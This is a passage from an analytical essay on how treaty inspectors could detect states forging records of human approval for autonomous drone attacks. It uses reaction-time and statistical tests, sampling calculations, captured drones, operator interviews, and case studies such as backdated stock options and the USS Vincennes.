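The hash is tiny, but a full recording of a band 20 megahertz wide takes up about 80 million bytes a second, or almost seven terabytes a day for each receiver. Armed forces would probably keep such recordings only briefly unless they expected a dispute. A log of detected signals would take up much less space, but it is weaker evidence of silence because nobody can search it later for a faint burst, as the American linguists did with the tape from 1983.

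A full recording could also help an honest state clear itself. If the enemy had recorded the encrypted burst at 14:03:25, the state could give inspectors the key for that one message, and they could decrypt the enemy's copy to see whether it contained A's signed order to attack that target. The state would have to use a separate key for each engagement, so that disclosing one did not expose the rest of its traffic. The treaty would also have to specify a cipher that ties each message to a single key. With some ciphers, including the one-time pad, a state could later compute a key that decrypted any burst of the right length into an order to fire.

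## Patterns across many engagements, and what operators say

The record of the 14:03 attack may pass every check, and perhaps no enemy receiver was listening. But a state that often used autonomous attacks would have to forge many records, and together they would have to look like the work of a limited number of people. Inspectors might therefore find faults in the whole set that they could not find in any single record.

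### Reactions too fast for a person

As Altmann noted, a reaction that seems too fast is a reason to challenge a record. Kallenborn adds that suitable sensors might detect the difference between a machine's response and a person's. Neither gives a threshold for "too fast". People take about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and considerably longer to recognize a vehicle and decide to attack it.

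A satellite relay delays both the video and the command by about 0.24 seconds each, so even a reflex press could not reach the drone until about 0.7 seconds after the target came into view. If an enemy's camera showed a vehicle leaving a tunnel and the missile leaving the drone 0.4 seconds later, nobody on that link could have fired in response to seeing the vehicle.

A might have expected the vehicle, however, and pressed just before it appeared. Anticipation could explain one such attack, but it is very unlikely to explain fifty. Slower reactions are much weaker evidence of forgery, because people can approve a target two seconds after it appears. A long run of two-second approvals would be as consistent with nominal approval as with forgery.

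### More attacks than the operators could handle

Altmann's other warning sign is a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the state could plausibly have operators for. Kallenborn also doubts that people could control hundreds of drones at once. But he notes that drones following pre-programmed GPS routes can have a similar effect, and supporters of arms control have shown little concern about those. He suggests watching whether the drones adapt to events.

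Suppose 120 drones each attack a different moving vehicle within three minutes. If an operator needs 30 seconds to find, assess and attack a target, each operator can handle six, and the state needs 20 operators. If its records name only eight, each had 12 seconds per attack on average. That might be possible for people who barely looked, so the treaty organization would first have to measure in trials how long the work takes. It could also check the records against each other, since records that look valid individually can't all be true if they place the same operator at different consoles in the same second.

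Inspectors could use time stamps to count the attacks from each console without opening any records. A state could lower the count per person by naming more operators, but each extra name would need a face and a key, and inspectors might ask to interview that person.

### Delays that vary too little

Software that inserts commands needs a rule for timing them. If it always put the command 2.3 seconds before the shot, the pattern would be obvious after a few records. A real operator's delays vary, and a few are very long.

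Suppose that in A's undisputed engagements, the time from the target's appearance to the press averages 8 seconds, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 seconds. If the delays followed a bell curve, the standard deviation in 40 further engagements would fall between about 2.3 and 3.7 seconds 95% of the time, and a value of 0.5 seconds would be extremely unlikely.

Real delays don't follow a bell curve, but inspectors could use simulation instead. *Just Post It* explains the method with playing cards, where you can learn how often an unusual hand occurs by dealing many hands and counting. A program would draw 40 of A's undisputed delays at random, record their spread, and repeat this 100,000 times. The share of draws with a spread of 0.5 seconds or less would estimate how often chance alone produces a spread that small.

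Researchers have tried similar tests on invented scientific data. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* compared 21 genuine sets of reaction times from the Stroop task, a color-naming test, with 28 that participants had made up. Tests of variance performed fairly well to excellently, but tests of the numbers' digits did no better than chance. In the simulations of *Using statistics to detect potential data fabrication* (2015), detection rates ranged from about 25% to 100% depending on how the forger worked, and the method wrongly flagged 8% of presumably genuine results. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, described the research on such tools as largely inconsistent.

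A state could also do better than those participants, because it would have thousands of A's genuine delays to copy from. The copied delays would pass a test of variance. Inspectors could look for relationships instead, for example whether A is slower at night or with small targets, but a good statistical model could reproduce those too.

The forger would find it harder to fit in the delay. Suppose an autonomous drone fires 0.8 seconds after the target comes into view. An 8-second delay copied from A's history would put the recorded press about seven seconds after the shot. The forger would have to falsify the timing of the video, which an enemy's recording might contradict, or make the drone wait as long as a person would, which would give up the speed that probably made autonomous attack attractive. A state that turned to autonomy because it had too few operators or a jammed link would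 lose much less by waiting, so timing tests would do little to expose its forgeries.

### The pattern that exposed backdated stock options

Economists have detected false dates on a large scale without knowing which individual dates were false. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the share price on the day of the grant. Some American companies made options more valuable by recording the grant date as an earlier day when the share price was low.

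In *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, Lie (2004) examined 5,977 grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. He could classify 1,668 as unscheduled, meaning they did not fall near the anniversary of an earlier grant. The shares did about 3% worse than a standard model predicted in the 30 trading days before these grants, then 2% better over the next ten days and almost another 2% better over the following 20. The pattern was much weaker for scheduled grants, which gave companies less freedom to choose the date.

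Lie found that even the part of the returns driven by the whole market was unusually low before the grants and high afterwards. Executives might foresee changes in their own company's share price, but he concluded that unless they could also forecast the market, companies must have chosen at least some dates in hindsight.

A rule change then provided a test. Before 29 August 2002, executives could often wait until after the end of the financial year to report a grant. From that date, the Securities and Exchange Commission required them to report within two business days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared 1,647 unscheduled grants from before the change with 3,735 from after it. Among large companies like those in the earlier sample, the average abnormal gain on the day after a grant fell from 1.26% to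 0.27%.

The remaining pattern depended on how quickly executives reported their grants. The 670 grants reported within one trading day showed no significant abnormal returns. For the 663 reported more than three trading days after the grant, the shares lost 3.1% in the 30 days before the grant and gained 7.3% in the 30 days after. Heron and Lie acknowledged that scandals such as Enron might have made executives more careful, but this would not explain why the pattern was stronger when reporting took longer.

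Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common backdating was. For 39,888 grants, they subtracted the return over the 20 trading days before the grant from the return over the 20 days after. Without manipulation, about half the differences should be negative. If companies manipulated a share p of the grants, and all of those had positive differences, the share of negative differences would be q = (1 − p)/2, so p = 1 − 2q. About 43% were negative, so p was roughly 14% (the exact estimate was 13.6%).

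For unscheduled grants priced at the market price, the estimate was 23.0% before the new rule and 10.0% after it. Under the new rule, it was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for late ones.

Lie had warned that his method might be useless for identifying the firms responsible. Investigators identified them from other evidence, and found 49 cases of backdating at the software company Mercury Interactive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probe Into Stock Options May Widen*, the researchers' work prompted a wave of federal investigations. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or faced official inquiries.

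Inspectors could also compare engagements whose hashes arrived promptly with those whose hashes arrived late. If the late records showed faster approvals or more commands just before the shot, the organization would have grounds to open more late records. It would have to compare engagements fought under similar conditions, because jamming delays hashes and changes how people fight.

The pattern would probably be fainter than it was with backdated stock options. Those companies all wanted a low price, and they could not alter the market's record of prices. A forged command only needs a recorded time before the shot, so the forger has less reason to skew the data in one direction.

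### How many records to check at random

If the state has forged 5% of its records and inspectors recognize every forgery they examine, the chance that 60 randomly chosen records are all genuine is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Inspectors who check 60 records therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 60.

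If inspectors recognize only one forgery in five, each check has a 1% chance of exposing one. The chance of exposing at least one forgery in 60 checks is then 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%, and restoring it to 95% would take 299 checks. If inspectors also wrongly flagged 2% of genuine records, those 299 checks would produce about six false alarms and three real finds. The organization would have to investigate all nine much more closely before accusing anyone.

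This calculation assumes that inspectors have an independent one-in-five chance of recognizing each forgery. If one program made them all, inspectors would probably recognize either all of them or none. If their methods had a one-in-five chance of working against that program, 60 checks would catch a forgery about 19% of the time, and 299 checks only 20%. In that case, using several unrelated tests would help more than checking more records.

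Inspectors can also choose where to look. Suppose all the forgeries come from the 10% of engagements fought under jamming, and half the records in that group are forged. Even if inspectors had only a one-in-five chance of recognizing each forgery, independently of the others, 60 checks within the group would expose at least one with 99.8% probability. Inspectors would still need random selection, because a state that learned which engagements they challenged could confine its forgeries to the others.

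These figures do not hold if the state can claim to have lost the records it does not want to show. A treaty could allow for a small rate of records lost in wartime and treat any losses above that rate as failed checks.

### What captured drones can show

Kallenborn points out that armies that use huge numbers of drones also lose huge numbers of them. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million. Investigators can sometimes recover flight logs and video from a downed drone, and can examine its parts. If it seems unable to receive remote input, he writes, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously. If it has no specialized AI chip, that is strong evidence that it could not attack by itself. Finding such a chip proves little, because a remotely operated drone may use one to steer toward a target that a person has chosen.

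Suppose the state's records show radio commands to one type of drone, and investigators find no receiver in any of 30 wrecks. If 10% of the drones had receivers, 30 randomly chosen drones would all lack one about 4% of the time (0.9^30). But wrecks are not a random sample, since drones without receivers may be lost more often. A crash can destroy a receiver, and the enemy can remove one. Examiners would look for signs of a receiver, such as an empty mounting, antenna cables or software that handles incoming commands, and would check for a fiber connection. Evidence from wrecks recovered by several parties would be harder to dismiss.

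Drones that can receive commands may also have an autonomous mode, so finding a receiver would do little to show whether a person commanded an attack. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defense industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could use the technology. Investigators might have learned what a Kargu-2 could do by examining a recovered one, but they would have needed its logs to learn which mode it was in. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators know their components less well than those of commercial models.

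### Interviewing operators

Operator A should know whether A gave the command. Inspectors could interview A alone, before A had seen the record, and ask what the vehicle was doing and who else was in the room. They could compare the answers with the screen video and a colleague's separate account. An official could coach A on the contents of the record, but would find it harder to anticipate questions about details it left out.

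An operator who took no part in a forgery might still confirm the false record, because denying having given the command would mean accusing their own commanders of breaking the treaty. The officer who revealed the false reports about strikes in Cambodia wrote to the Senate after he had left the Air Force.

Weapons inspectors in Iraq faced this problem in the winter of 2002–03. Security Council Resolution 1441 allowed them to interview people without Iraqi officials present and to take interviewees and their families abroad. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspection commission, told the Council in January 2003 that his team had asked 11 people in Baghdad for interviews and none would speak to them in private.

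A treaty could reduce the pressure by having inspectors interview many randomly chosen operators, so that a state could not easily tell who had talked. If each operator who had helped with a forgery had a 2% chance of admitting it, 60 interviews with such operators would have about a 70% chance of producing at least one admission. Operators whose names software had used without their knowledge would have nothing to confess, but they might say that they were off duty that day.

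### False memories aboard the USS Vincennes

An operator's account can also be wrong without being dishonest. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with data the ship's combat system recorded on tape.

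Several crew members remembered the aircraft descending toward the ship. The tapes showed that it had climbed continuously and was at 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile. The ship's radio warnings had given rising altitudes, from 4,000 to 10,000 feet. Several of the crew recalled 7,800 feet, and one said he hadn't been able to get the number out of his mind. Fogarty's team found that the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the plane fell toward the water.

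Crew members also believed that the aircraft was transmitting a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the tapes contained only a civilian code. One operator had left his equipment set to the range of Bandar Abbas airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

These errors entered the official record within hours. A report from the ship described an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots, but the tapes showed the airliner flying at about 385 knots. A Navy medical team, called in to explain the discrepancy, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced they are under attack unconsciously fit the data to that belief.

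The Navy was investigating its own crew, who had good reason to remember a threatening aircraft. Still, the evidence supports an honest mistake better than a conspiracy. Immediately after the incident, the Navy sent the tapes by hand to its weapons laboratory, with a record of who had held them. To falsify the evidence, the crew would have had to change those tapes. Their account can also be checked against that of the commander of another ship, the frigate USS *Sides*, who recalled the airliner at 11,000 feet and had judged it no threat. A Pentagon spokesman said that the *Sides* and the Dubai control tower had both reported that the plane was not descending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*.

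### Telling error from forgery

If the record shows a press at 14:03:25.1 and A remembers none, A may have forgotten one press among dozens. If A remembers pressing before the shot and the record shows a later press, A may be as mistaken as the crew of the *Vincennes*. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't justify an accusation, and inspectors would need to find out how it arose.

An accidental fault usually affects more than the disputed record. A console clock running three seconds slow would put the wrong time on every entry it stamped that day, including log-ins and training runs. A forger would have little reason to put the same error in records that nobody was likely to question. Inspectors could also try to reproduce the fault, as Fogarty's team did when it traced the F-14 code to a likely equipment setting.

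Genuine faults should also sometimes hurt the state, for example by making a lawful command look late. If inspectors found 12 unrelated timing faults and all 12 helped the state, the odds of that happening by chance would be 1 in 4,096, assuming each fault was equally likely to help or hurt. Inspectors would have to count faults rather than records, because one slow clock could affect a dozen records. This test suits machine data better than memories. For example, the *Vincennes* crew were apparently sincere, but their main errors all made the aircraft seem more threatening.

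Inspectors would also look at what the state did with the original data. The Navy preserved tapes that contradicted its own sailors. The administrator in Moscow deleted backups shortly before WADA's visit. Armies at war also lose data for innocent reasons, so a loss would be most suspicious if it followed a request for the record. Forgery would be a much more likely explanation if the mismatches occurred mainly in attacks that were already suspect, such as those with reaction times under a second, and rarely in training flights from the same consoles.
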